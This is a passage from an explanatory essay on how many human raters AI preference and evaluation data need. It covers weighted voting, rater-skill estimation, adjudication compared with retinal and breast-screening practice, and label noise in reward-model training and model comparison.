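w = log(p / (1 − p))

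The answer with the larger total weight wins. Adding the logarithms of odds is equivalent to multiplying the odds, so this is Wald's calculation with a different p for each rater.

A rater who is right 95 percent of the time has odds of 19 to 1. Two raters who are each right 75 percent of the time have odds of 3 to 1 each, or 9 to 1 together when they agree. If both disagree with the 95 percent rater, the vote should go to the better rater, who will be right in 19 out of 28 such cases. A simple majority vote of the three is right 91.9 percent of the time, less often than the best rater alone. Correct weights bring accuracy back to 95 percent, but the two weaker raters then never change the result, so the developer could have skipped them. Adding a third 75 percent rater could change the result, because the three weaker raters have combined odds of 27 to 1 when they all agree, which outweighs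 19 to 1.

The developer can also use the weights to decide when to stop, by adding them up on each side and stopping when the difference reaches log(99), where one answer is 99 percent likely to be right. Two matching verdicts from raters who are each right 95 percent of the time are enough, because their combined odds are 361 to 1. Raters who are right 75 percent of the time need a lead of five verdicts.

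### Estimating skill without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate each rater is. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate this from the raters' labels alone, by alternating between estimating the correct labels and estimating each rater's accuracy. Karger and colleagues explain that the original problem was to classify patients when several clinicians had given different labels.

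Suppose rater X is right 95 percent of the time, raters Y and Z are right 75 percent of the time, and all three judge a very large set of items. The developer sees only their verdicts. One simple version of the method goes like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater with the provisional answers. X matches 91 percent of them, and Y and Z match 81 percent each.
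3. Treat those percentages as accuracies and recalculate how likely each answer is to be right. At this point, Y and Z together still outvote X, with odds of 18.8 against 10.4.
4. Compare the raters with the new answers, counting each possible answer in proportion to its probability.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

After a few rounds, X starts to outvote the other two, and the accuracy estimates eventually settle at 95, 75 and 75 percent. This works because X agrees with each of the others on 72.5 percent of items, while Y and Z agree with each other on only 62.5 percent. If mistakes are independent, the rater who agrees most with the others is the most accurate.

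That signal is hard to detect with few items. On 100 items, the margin of error for the 62.5 percent figure is about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the gap between the two agreement rates. Karger and colleagues add that the result can depend heavily on the starting values. Khetan and Oh cite later work showing that a version with carefully chosen starting values is close to the best possible when every rater judges every item.

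Shared error is a more serious problem, because the method treats agreement as a sign of skill. If Y and Z both trust answers with impressive citations and X checks whether the citations exist, Y and Z will often outvote X, and the method may give X a low estimated accuracy. The weighted vote would then be worse than a simple majority.

### From a mixed crowd to a few experts

The possible gain from weighting depends on how much raters differ. In the least favourable crowd, the number of judgments needed grows as 1/q² with majority voting but only as 1/q with the reliability-weighted method of Karger and colleagues. Here q is again the average of (2p − 1)² across raters.

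The gap is largest when some raters always know the answer and the rest answer at random. In the earlier example, 63 percent of raters always know the answer, and a majority vote needs eleven raters to get 99 percent of labels right. If the developer could tell the two groups apart, four raters would be enough. The label would be wrong only if all four answered at random and the final guess was also wrong, which happens 0.9 percent of the time.

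When all raters are equally skilled, the best weights are equal, so weighting gains nothing. Experts who have passed the same screening are probably closer to this case. If half of them are right 87 percent of the time and half 77 percent, knowing which experts are in which group would save only about 5 percent of judgments at strict targets. With three raters, weights can change the label only if one rater's odds of being right exceed the product of the other two's odds. If the other two are right 81.6 percent of the time, the third would have to be right more than 95.2 percent of the time. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* gives the general conditions under which the weighted rule and a simple majority coincide.

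Each rater also has to judge enough items for the developer to learn their skill. Karger and colleagues found that their method beats majority voting only if

(judgments per item − 1) × (items per rater − 1) × q² > 1

Below this threshold, they saw no improvement over majority voting with their method or with others like Dawid and Skene's. In their colour-comparison experiment, q was about 0.175, and the formula predicted that their method would start to beat majority voting at around five judgments per item, but it took around eight. For experts with a q of 0.4 and three judgments per item, the threshold is only five items per expert. That is easy to meet with short comparisons, but takes each expert more than five hours on tasks like GDPval's. Estimating each expert's accuracy precisely takes many more items.

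Karger and colleagues' pessimistic result about adaptive assignment depends on an anonymous crowd whose raters come and go. They expect much larger savings if a developer can identify good raters and give them more of the work, and a developer with a stable group of experts is better placed to do this. It takes a majority vote of nine raters who are each right 75 percent of the time to match one rater who is right 95 percent of the time. Finding such a rater is worth the work only if the experts really differ that much, and the safest way to find out is to test them on items with independently established answers.

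## What does adjudication add, and what does it cost?

Adjudication settles a disputed item through discussion or by passing it to another, usually senior, rater who knows that the first raters disagreed. It takes little expert time when disputes are rare, and it can correct mistakes that a majority vote would keep. But it covers only disputed items, so it misses any mistakes on which the first raters agreed. When two raters agree on 70 percent of items, even a perfect adjudicator can get only 96.6 percent of the labels correct.

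### Three ways to settle a dispute

Imagine a user who takes lithium asks an AI model which painkiller to use for back pain. Answer 1 explains clearly how to take ibuprofen. Answer 2 is clumsier but recommends paracetamol, because ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level. Doctor X overlooks the lithium and picks answer 1, while Doctor Y notices it and picks answer 2.

A third doctor who votes independently sees only the item and may overlook the lithium, just as X did. An adjudicator also sees the earlier verdicts and usually the reasons for them.

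With a *senior tie-breaker*, one experienced doctor reads both sets of notes and decides alone. Y's note mentions lithium, so the tie-breaker will probably check it. This takes only one person's time, but the label depends on that person's judgment. A tie-breaker who doesn't see the notes only adds another independent vote, though perhaps a more accurate one.

In *anonymous written rounds*, often called the Delphi method, X and Y read each other's reasons without knowing who wrote them, then vote again. They repeat this until they agree or the developer ends the process. Because the reasons are anonymous, rank can't sway anyone, but each round takes time from every rater.

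In a *live discussion*, raters can ask each other questions and may find that they have been applying different rules. Twenty minutes of discussion among three doctors takes an hour of expert time. The most senior or confident doctor may also win the argument despite being wrong.

### The arithmetic of two raters and an adjudicator

Let *a* be the adjudicator's accuracy on disputed items, and *c* the expert time that one adjudication takes, counted in single judgments. Two raters are both right on a share p² of items and split on 2p(1 − p), which equals 1 − A. So

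share of labels right = p² + 2p(1 − p) × a

judgments per item = 2 + (1 − A) × c

At 70 percent agreement, these come to 0.666 + 0.3a and 2 + 0.3c. The table compares some possible adjudicators with the purely independent votes of the previous section:

| Procedure at 70% agreement | Labels right | Cost in judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, ordinary third vote on splits | 91.1% | 2.3 |
| Two raters, adjudicator with a = 90%, c = 1 | 93.6% | 2.3 |
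| Two raters, adjudicator with a = 95%, c = 2 | 95.1% | 2.6 |
| Two raters, perfect adjudicator, c = 3 | 96.6% | 2.9 |
| Independent votes until one answer leads by two | 95.2% | 2.9 |
| Three raters who discuss every split, a = 95%, c = 3 | 97.1% | 4.4 |
| Independent votes until one answer leads by three | 98.9% | 4.6 |

Adjudication doesn't do especially well here. When two raters split, the developer could instead ask fresh pairs of raters until a pair agrees, which is the same as waiting for a lead of two. That takes another 2.9 judgments on average and gives the right answer 95.2 percent of the time. An adjudicator who takes as long as those 2.9 judgments has to be right on more than 95 percent of disputed items to be worth using. Disputed items are probably harder than average, so a senior expert's overall accuracy would overestimate *a*.

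The comparison assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which favours the fresh pairs. If most doctors overlook the lithium, a fresh pair will probably agree on the wrong answer. An adjudicator who reads Y's note is much more likely to label the case correctly. Adjudication is therefore most useful when one rater has noticed something that the others would accept once they saw it.

Items on which all the first raters are wrong limit how accurate adjudication can make the labels. With two raters who agree on 70 percent of items, that share is (1 − p)², or 3.4 percent, where p is each rater's accuracy. Starting with three raters and referring every item on which any of them disagrees reduces the share to (1 − p)³, or 0.6 percent, but the developer then has to refer 45 percent of items instead of 30 percent.

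| Agreement | Two raters: items referred | Two raters: ceiling | Three raters: items referred | Three raters: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 92.4% | 60% | 97.9% |
| 70% | 30% | 96.6% | 45% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 20% | 98.7% | 30% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 99.7% | 15% | 99.99% |

With three raters and 70 percent agreement, the majority is right on 81.6 percent of the items that split two to one. An adjudicator who overrules majorities and is right less often than that makes the labels worse.

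Shared errors lower these ceilings a lot. In the earlier dataset where one item in ten misleads most raters, agreement is still 70 percent, but the ceiling falls to 90.3 percent with two first raters and 94.0 percent with three.

### What eye specialists changed after talking

The most detailed comparison of voting and discussion comes from research on diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that doctors grade from photographs as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 images independently, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

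Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 images, or 6.2 percent, and made it more severe on 97 of them. The consensus grade was moderate or worse for 210 images. Individual specialists had caught 74 to 82 percent of these, or 88 percent by majority vote.

On 80 images, the majority had seen no disease but the consensus found some, including 22 moderate cases. The panel reviewed only disputed images, so one specialist had presumably seen something that the other two missed or discounted. Discussion lets that specialist point to the spot on the retina instead of simply being outvoted.

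These figures may overstate the benefit of discussion, because the same three people produced both the votes and the consensus, and the comparison treats the consensus as correct. An AI model that the team trained on unadjudicated images provides some evidence that the changes were improvements. The team scored how well the model separated diseased from healthy images, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With sharper images, the model's score for detecting mild or worse disease rose from 0.952 to 0.984 against the consensus grades, but by only about 0.01 against the majority grades. If the specialists had merely given in to their most forceful colleague, there would be no obvious reason for sharper images to help the model match the consensus. However, the team had chosen the model's settings using other adjudicated images, which may have biased the result.

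The discussions also corrected mistakes that the specialists made repeatedly. Dust on a camera lens can look like a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, and it appears in the same place in many photographs. Some specialists had also been using a wider area of the retina than the protocol specified when deciding whether swelling needed a referral. They noticed this because someone explained a verdict, and the panel then reassessed every image where such swelling might be present, which is one way to get past the ceiling.

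Different adjudication panels can reach very similar grades. *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues, 2019) compared in-person adjudication with remote procedures in which specialists reviewed images at different times through an online tool. The grades from four remote panels agreed with the in-person grades, with kappas between 0.92 and 0.96. This suggests that personality didn't decide the disputes, though the panels could still share errors that come from similar training. Panels that also recorded specific features of each image, using a structured rubric, needed fewer rounds to settle a case.

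A smaller study found voting slightly more reproducible than adjudication. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) graded 129 eyes on a 12-step scale by three methods (a single reader, two readers with a senior adjudicator, and majority rule), then repeated each one. Weighted kappa exceeded 0.8 for all three and was highest for majority rule. But majority rule left 11 percent of eyes without a usable grade, compared with 1.5 percent for the other methods. If the ungraded eyes were the hard cases, leaving them out would have raised its kappa. The researchers recommend two readers with an adjudicator, mainly because it loses less data.

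Krause and colleagues say adjudication takes significant time and resources, but don't report hours. They limited the work by adjudicating 3,737 images to guide their choice of model, only 0.22 percent as many as they used for training. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), a study of a screening programme in Thailand, saved time by ignoring disagreements between no disease and mild disease, which matter less for referral. In the data from Krause and colleagues, 62 of the 113 changed grades were between those two levels, so the rule could avoid a lot of work. But it is risky, because a reader who grades an image as mild may be the only one to have noticed any sign of disease in an eye that the panel would grade as moderate.

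Discussion may work better on retinal images than on chatbot answers, because specialists can point to a lesion and use the grading scale to interpret it. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a model that predicted expert disagreement on retinal images with a score of 0.78, where 0.5 is guessing, which was much better than their own model did on HealthBench. They suggest that standardised image grading gives a stronger signal of which cases will be difficult. Raters discussing preference items with no settled answer can reach a compromise, but they have no comparable evidence to point to.

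### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening programmes use adjudication on a far larger scale. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides, in a step the programme calls arbitration. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the results for 1,119,191 women.

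The readers disagreed on 3.4 percent of the women. At that rate, an arbitration that took as long as ten readings would raise the total from 2 readings per woman to about 2.3. The rate is low because nearly all mammograms are normal. When the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision, the counts imply that the two disagreed on about half of the women whom at least one of them wanted to recall. For a dataset of mostly borderline items, the expert time per item would likely be closer to that for preference data.

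Arbitration prevents many unnecessary recalls. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, which covers 401,682 women, the first reader alone would have recalled 9.57 percent of women at their first screening and 3.90 percent at later ones. After arbitration, the recall rates were 7.52 and 3.01 percent. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, studied 805,206 women and found that a second reader with arbitration reduced recalls and detected more cancers than a single reader.

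Most arbitrations still find no cancer. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reviewed 5,635 arbitrations at one English service. The third reader recalled 27 percent of the women, and 128 had cancer, or one for every 44 arbitrations. Those cancers were 3.6 percent of all cancers in the audit.

The share was much higher in Norway, where two radiologists score each mammogram and a consensus meeting reviews it if either sees anything suspicious. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, only one radiologist had flagged the mammogram in 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening detected (23 percent). The programme would have missed these cancers at that screening if it had investigated only the cases that both radiologists flagged.

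The Norwegian figures also illustrate the limit on what adjudication can catch. Doctors diagnosed another 911 cancers in the two years after a screening that had found none. The consensus meeting had considered and dismissed 117 of these, and another 59 followed a recall that found no cancer. That leaves about 735 women whom both radiologists had apparently cleared, so no meeting discussed them. Many of those tumours may have been invisible or absent at the time, so 735 is an upper limit on the number a closer look could have caught.

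The number of disputes also depends on who does the first readings. *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting* (Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas, 2024) compared two teams at a Scottish centre where most of the women had symptoms. The experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms, and a later, less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738, about three times the rate. Using cheaper, less experienced first raters can therefore create more work for the senior people who settle their disputes.

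Some centres also review cases on which both readers agree. In *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?*, Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues describe a weekly meeting to discuss every recall proposed by one or both readers. Participants discussed 395 of 2,673 mammograms and decided not to recall 183 of the women. Reviewing proposed recalls can correct a false alarm that both readers raise, but it can't catch a cancer that both miss.

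### When adjudicators disagree with each other

An error in a long chatbot answer, like an abnormality in a mammogram, can be a small detail in a lot of normal material. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had medical professionals, students and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. They then had GPT-5 look for errors and sent 834 sections of the answers to adjudicators. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others were fact-checkers who had to find published evidence.

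The first annotators had disagreed on 402 of these sections. Another 389 were in the pool only because GPT-5 had flagged an error where the annotators had seen none. A rule that referred only human disagreements would have left these out, yet the adjudicators judged that most of the pool contained errors. Against labels that included the medical experts' rulings, a single first annotator found only 21 percent of the errors. If such annotators missed errors independently, two would both miss 62 percent. Referring items where an AI judge disagrees with the annotators is an inexpensive way to find some of these, though GPT-5 also missed errors that people had caught.

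The adjudicators were much less consistent than the retina panels. Two medical experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81 percent, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.05. They agreed mostly because they called nearly every section an error. The experts gave 26 verdicts of "no error", and the other expert agreed with only 4 of them. When two fact-checkers judged the same section, they agreed 67 percent of the time.

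If every section had a right answer, these rates limit average accuracy to 90 percent for the experts and 84 percent for the fact-checkers, by the earlier formula (1 + A)/2. An adjudicator with 90 percent accuracy would bring the two-rater procedure at 70 percent agreement to 93.6 percent correct labels, well short of its ceiling. Cecil and Freedman recommend treating an adjudicator's ruling as another perspective and not as the final truth, which seems right for their data. But each of these adjudicators worked alone, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better by discussing the sections together.

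### Does discussion find the truth or just end the argument?

The researchers in the summarization study agreed on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed. That rate would imply an accuracy of 97 percent if they had rated independently, but it doesn't here because the discussion made their judgments dependent on each other.

Two raters could settle every split by adopting the verdict of whoever sounds more confident. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, they settle half the splits correctly (*a* = 50 percent). With 70 percent initial agreement, they end up agreeing on everything, and 0.666 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 81.6 percent of their labels are right. One rater working alone would be just as accurate in less than half the expert hours. If they always defer to the senior rater, the labels are exactly as accurate as the senior rater's own, so the junior rater's work doesn't improve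 them.

Cooper and colleagues measured deference in mammogram reading by comparing second readers who could see the first reader's decision with those who couldn't. When the first reader wanted a recall, the second disagreed 38.6 percent of the time without seeing that decision and 33.0 percent of the time after seeing it. When the first reader didn't want a recall, seeing the decision made almost no difference.

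When a rater defers to the first rater instead of disagreeing, the split never reaches an adjudicator. The drop from 38.6 to 33.0 percent means about one split in seven disappeared. If the same share disappeared from a preference dataset with 70 percent agreement, and the first rater was wrong in half of those cases, the highest label accuracy possible with a perfect adjudicator would fall from 96.6 to 94.4 percent.

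In screening, the harm seems to have been modest. When the second reader worked blind, 22.1 percent of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6 percent otherwise, and cancer detection rates were about the same. Part of the difference may come from the centres themselves, since first readers also recalled fewer women at centres where second readers worked blind. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that less experienced readers relied on more experienced partners, with no adverse effect on the service's results. Following a better reader is often sensible, but it means the developer pays for a second opinion that adds less information than an independent one would.

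An annotator's reasons can mislead an adjudicator, just as a verdict can. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators read the comments of whoever had flagged an error, and some who had at first seen no error changed their minds. The medical experts upheld 87 percent of the errors that first annotators had marked, while the fact-checkers upheld 75 percent. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the comments may have swayed the experts more, or that the experts understood clinical details that the fact-checkers didn't.

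A developer can reduce these problems without giving up discussion. The first raters should record their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, so that their disagreements stay on record. Adjudicators can record a verdict before reading the arguments, as the medical experts did in Cecil and Freedman's study, so that the developer can count how often the arguments changed it. Removing names makes it harder for raters to defer to rank. Asking raters for a source, or for the exact sentence that contains the error, lets a junior rater challenge a senior rater with more than an opinion.

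None of this proves that the changed verdicts are better. To test that, the developer can mix in items with independently established answers, attach a persuasive but wrong comment to some of them, and measure how often the adjudicators follow it. Adjudicating some items on which the first raters agreed would also give an estimate of the errors missed when only disagreements are adjudicated.

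## When is one label per item enough?

One label per item is usually enough when a later step averages over many labels, as in training a reward model or ranking two AI models. It is too few when someone relies on each label separately, as with an answer key or a safety verdict. Neither averaging over more items nor adding raters corrects a mistake that the raters share.

### Training a reward model

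Most labels for training come from paid raters, but companies also ask ordinary users to pick between two answers, and nobody checks how carefully they choose. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, describe such a user with a number η between 0 and 1 for attentiveness:

P(user picks answer 1) = 1/2 + η × (P(careful rater picks answer 1) − 1/2)

A user with η = 0 chooses between the two answers at random, and a user with η = 1 chooses like a careful rater. If 80 percent of careful raters prefer answer 1, users with η = 0.6 will pick it 68 percent of the time. In the reward model's formula, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so it shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. Answer 1 still gets the higher score, as it would for any η above zero.

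With one label per item, the reward model never receives that 68 percent directly. It learns from features that many items share. If a rater wrongly prefers an answer with an arithmetic mistake, hundreds of other labels that favour correct arithmetic outweigh that label.

A developer can compensate for smaller score gaps when tuning a model. Stiennon and colleagues tuned their summarization model to maximise the reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the original model, where β is a constant. Halving every score gap has the same effect as doubling β, so choosing a smaller β can offset it. This works less well if raters are more careless on some topics than on others, because the gaps then shrink unevenly.

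Random errors increase the amount of data needed for training. If a rater is right with probability p, the number of labels needed to learn a pattern grows roughly as 1/(2p − 1)², provided that each item gives only a little information about the pattern. Since (2p − 1)² equals 2A − 1, where A is the agreement between two raters, 1,000 single labels at 70 percent agreement are about as useful for training as 400 perfect ones.

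A majority vote of three makes each label more valuable but costs three judgments:

| Agreement | Value of a single label (perfect label = 1) | Value of a three-vote label | Value per judgment with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

In every row, a judgment on a new item is worth at least 1.5 times as much as one used for a three-vote label. The advantage is largest when raters agree most, because a second opinion then rarely changes anything.

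These values assume that new items are free. A prompt and two AI answers cost almost nothing next to an expert's time, but other items are expensive. If making an item costs as much as c judgments, an item with one label costs c + 1 and an item with three votes costs c + 3. At 70 percent agreement, three votes are better value once c exceeds about 1.9. The break-even point is 1.1 at 60 percent agreement and 3.5 at 80 percent. A GDPval task takes a professional several times as long to do as to judge, so three votes would clearly be better value if every training item needed new professional work. Three votes are also the better choice when a developer has run out of suitable items.

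*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier papers on the trade-off between labeling more items and collecting more labels per item. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied when it helps to collect several noisy labels for a training example that has one correct answer. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) argued that training data benefits more from new items with one label each than from repeated labels.

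Stiennon and colleagues also collected one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. With three votes each, the same number of labels would have covered about 21,600 comparisons instead of 64,832. At their 72 percent agreement, the smaller dataset would have been roughly 55 percent as useful for training as the one they collected.

### Should a developer throw out doubtful labels?

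Stiennon and colleagues tried removing labels given with low confidence. These labels were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was more accurate when they were included. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help either.

The arithmetic above suggests why. If all labels count equally in training, adding a small batch of weaker labels helps as long as their η is more than half that of the rest. Labelers who are right 83 percent of the time have an η of 0.66, so the weaker labels need an η above 0.33, or about 67 percent accuracy. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65 percent of the time on the hardest comparisons. If the researchers were right 83 percent of the time, those labelers were right about 73 percent of the time, which is above the threshold, so their labels are worth keeping.

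Users who click at random are below that threshold, and removing them should help. To find them, Cai and Li generate one of the two answers with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users pick the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users pick each about half the time. Cai and Li report that filtering users this way improved the models they trained.

The method needs a good estimate of how often a careful user would prefer the stronger model. If a user picks that model 60 percent of the time, the user could be fully attentive and the two models close in quality. Alternatively, the stronger model could be better every time, with the user attentive for only 20 percent of the choices (η = 0.2) and picking at random for the rest. The method could also classify unusual taste as carelessness, for instance if someone prefers the weaker model's shorter answers.

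Filtering by agreement between raters has a different problem, because it also selects which items remain. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, had people compare videos of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority verdict became the label. The researchers then trained the figure on 100 pairs chosen in three ways. A score of 1 means that it did as well as a figure trained on the task's true reward:

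| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 with most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| The 100 with least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Training on random pairs worked better than training on high-agreement pairs on two tasks, and the difference on the third was within the noise. One possible reason is that people agree most when one video is obviously better, so a reward model trained only on those pairs learns little about videos that are close in quality. The result is evidence against keeping only the items on which raters agree, but it doesn't show whether single labels are good enough, because every label already combined 50 votes.

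### Errors that training keeps

Everything so far assumes that raters' errors are random. Suppose instead that raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time. The reward model will learn to add about 0.4, the natural logarithm of 60/40, to the score of the longer answer. A larger dataset will make that estimate more precise but won't remove the bias. Tuning for high scores will then make answers longer.

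In an earlier OpenAI project by Ziegler and colleagues, labelers thought the model's summaries were good, while the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Extra labels from the same people would have trained the model more firmly towards the wrong standard. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave the labelers in their later summarization project detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback.

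Their own models also learned to write longer summaries. People preferred the largest model's summaries to human-written ones about 70 percent of the time, and about 65 percent of the time after the team controlled for length. Whether that 5-point difference is an error depends on how much detail a reader wants from a summary.

A developer who buys one label per item still needs a way to notice drift or bias in the labelers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between summaries from one fixed model and human-written summaries in most batches, and checked how often labelers preferred each. A change over time would have meant that the labelers' standards were drifting. This check doesn't require two people to judge the same item, but it can't detect a bias that labelers have from the start. Researchers have to judge some items themselves to detect that.

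### Comparing two models

Random errors in test labels also shrink the differences between systems' average scores without reversing them. Suppose an AI judge must pick the better of two answers, and one version of the judge is right 80 percent of the time and another 76 percent. They will score about 69 and 66 percent against single labels from raters who agree with each other 70 percent of the time. The better version still scores higher on average, but by 2.5 points instead of 4.

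If the two versions give different verdicts on 20 percent of items, this is how much data it takes for the expected gap to reach the usual 5 percent significance level:

| Label | Items needed | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect label | 480 | – |
| One rater | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Majority of three | 710 | 2,130 |
| Majority of eleven | 500 | 5,500 |

Using single labels takes the fewest expert hours to find out which version is better. The scores are about 10 points too low, though, so they don't measure how good either version is. With a reliable estimate of rater accuracy p, a developer can correct a score by subtracting 0.5, dividing by 2p − 1 and adding 0.5 back, which turns 69 percent into 80 percent. The correction fails if the AI judge and the raters tend to make the same mistakes.

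The best test on real ratings is a machine translation study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024). Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. Three translators rated every system's version of each document. The researchers drew subsets of these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checked how often all the significant differences between systems in one study had the same direction in another.

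With the same number of ratings, studies that collected one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings of the systems than studies that collected two ratings on half as many documents. Two translators' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 on a single English–Chinese document but 0.85 over all the documents that both had rated, because their disagreements about individual documents largely cancelled out.

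The result depends on how items are assigned to raters. If a strict translator rates most of one system's output, that system will look worse than it is. The English–German rankings were roughly twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when the work was assigned freely. In a preference comparison, the same rater automatically judges both answers. Stable rankings can still be wrong if all the translators share a bias.

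### When the spread of opinion matters

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues at Google (2025) argue that one to five raters per item are often too few. They simulated tests of two models on data modelled on five sets of human ratings. Model A gave the same mix of verdicts as people, and model B was a slightly distorted copy. The researchers looked for the smallest total number of judgments that reliably showed A to be better, and for the best number of raters per item at that total.

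*Accuracy*, one of several quality measures used, compares the model's most common verdict with the most common human verdict. *Total variation*, another measure, compares the full split of verdicts, so a model that calls a comment toxic 55 percent of the time loses points if 90 percent of people call it toxic.

| Dataset | Accuracy: judgments | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: judgments | Total variation: raters per item |
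|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five datasets. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) therefore advise using more items to test whether a model matches the majority, and often more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion.

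There is reason for some scepticism about the large numbers of raters per item for total variation. With 120 raters per item, a budget of 1,000 judgments covers only eight items, and the last row covers just one. So few items can be enough in a simulation where model B is distorted by the same proportion on every item. But real models are good at some topics and bad at others, and eight items can't represent all of those topics. Pandita and colleagues also found that the confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with one to eight raters per item. They haven't tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

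The simulated advantage of single labels for accuracy is also less certain than it appears in the table. The simulator gives each model as many responses per item as there are human raters, then uses the model's most common response. With many responses, this vote removes much of model B's distortion, which makes the two models harder to tell apart. In an ordinary benchmark, a model answers each item once, so adding raters improves only the human labels.

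*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* resamples real ratings instead of using the artificial distributions. For the toxic comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20, keeping track of those batches raised the number of judgments needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500, though one rater per item remained best. But for DICES and D3code, the tests of accuracy that needed the fewest judgments used 40 and 100 raters per item, whereas one and two were best in the earlier simulation. The best number of raters evidently depends on how the simulation generates its ratings.

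The choice of measure matters for numerical scores too. In simulations by Homan and colleagues, it was better to add items when counting how many items each model won, and better to add raters when measuring the average size of each model's errors. If two models' errors on an item are 0.10 and 0.12, a small change in the human average always changes the size of the errors but usually not the winner. Preference tests normally count wins, so they should benefit more from new items than from more raters.

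### When each label has to be right

Averages can be accurate even when many of the labels behind them are wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI answers about children's medicines are dangerous, and one doctor who is right 81.6 percent of the time checks each answer. The doctor will catch about 82 of the dangerous answers, miss 18, and wrongly flag about 165 safe ones. That makes 247 flagged answers, or 24.7 percent. Anyone who knows the doctor's accuracy can use the earlier correction to recover the true rate of 10 percent:

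(0.247 − 0.184) / 0.632 ≈ 0.10

The developer can't tell from the correction which 18 answers the doctor missed. If the developer shows users every answer the doctor passed, wrongly blocking a safe answer doesn't protect a child who gets a dangerous dose because of one the doctor missed.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the developer can collect extra judgments only where the worse error could occur. A second doctor could check only the 753 answers that the first one passed. If the two doctors' mistakes are independent, this reduces the number of missed dangerous answers from 18 to about 3 and requires an average of 1.75 judgments per answer. It also raises the number of wrongly flagged answers to about 300, so a senior doctor might then review the flagged answers.

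Errors in an answer key become a problem when models get good. Suppose that a majority of three experts gets 92 percent of a key right, and a model gets 99 percent of the items right. The model will disagree with the key on about 8.8 items in 100, and the key will be wrong on 7.9 of those. A developer who studies the model's apparent failures would spend nine tenths of the time on mistakes in the key, and might train the model to repeat them.

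Rater errors also affect tests of an AI judge against human labels. A judge that is right 95 percent of the time would match single labels from our usual raters only 78 percent of the time, but would match the majority label of eleven raters 94 percent of the time. A developer who requires 90 percent agreement would therefore reject this judge if they tested it against single labels. If the judge shares the raters' biases, it can instead look better than it is.

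Reference sets are also small compared with the work that depends on them. Eleven judgments on each of 500 items is 5,500 judgments, but the AI judge may label millions of answers. The known-answer items that developers use to test raters need similar care, since an error in the answer key counts against raters who answered correctly.

Riley and colleagues recommend a single professional rating per item for ranking machine translation systems. They also cite a 2015 study of non-expert raters by Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, which concluded that scoring an individual translation accurately takes at least 15 ratings. Some of that difference is due to the raters' skill, but ranking systems is also easier because it averages over many translations.

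The table below assumes 70 percent agreement, mostly independent mistakes and, except where opinion itself is the subject, items with a right answer:

| Use of the labels | Sensible number of raters per item |
|---|---|
| Training a reward model, with plenty of cheap items | 1, with a second rater on 10 to 20 percent of items to measure agreement |
| Training on items that are scarce or cost more than about two judgments to make | 3 |
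| Choosing the better of two models | 1, with the same rater judging both models on each item |
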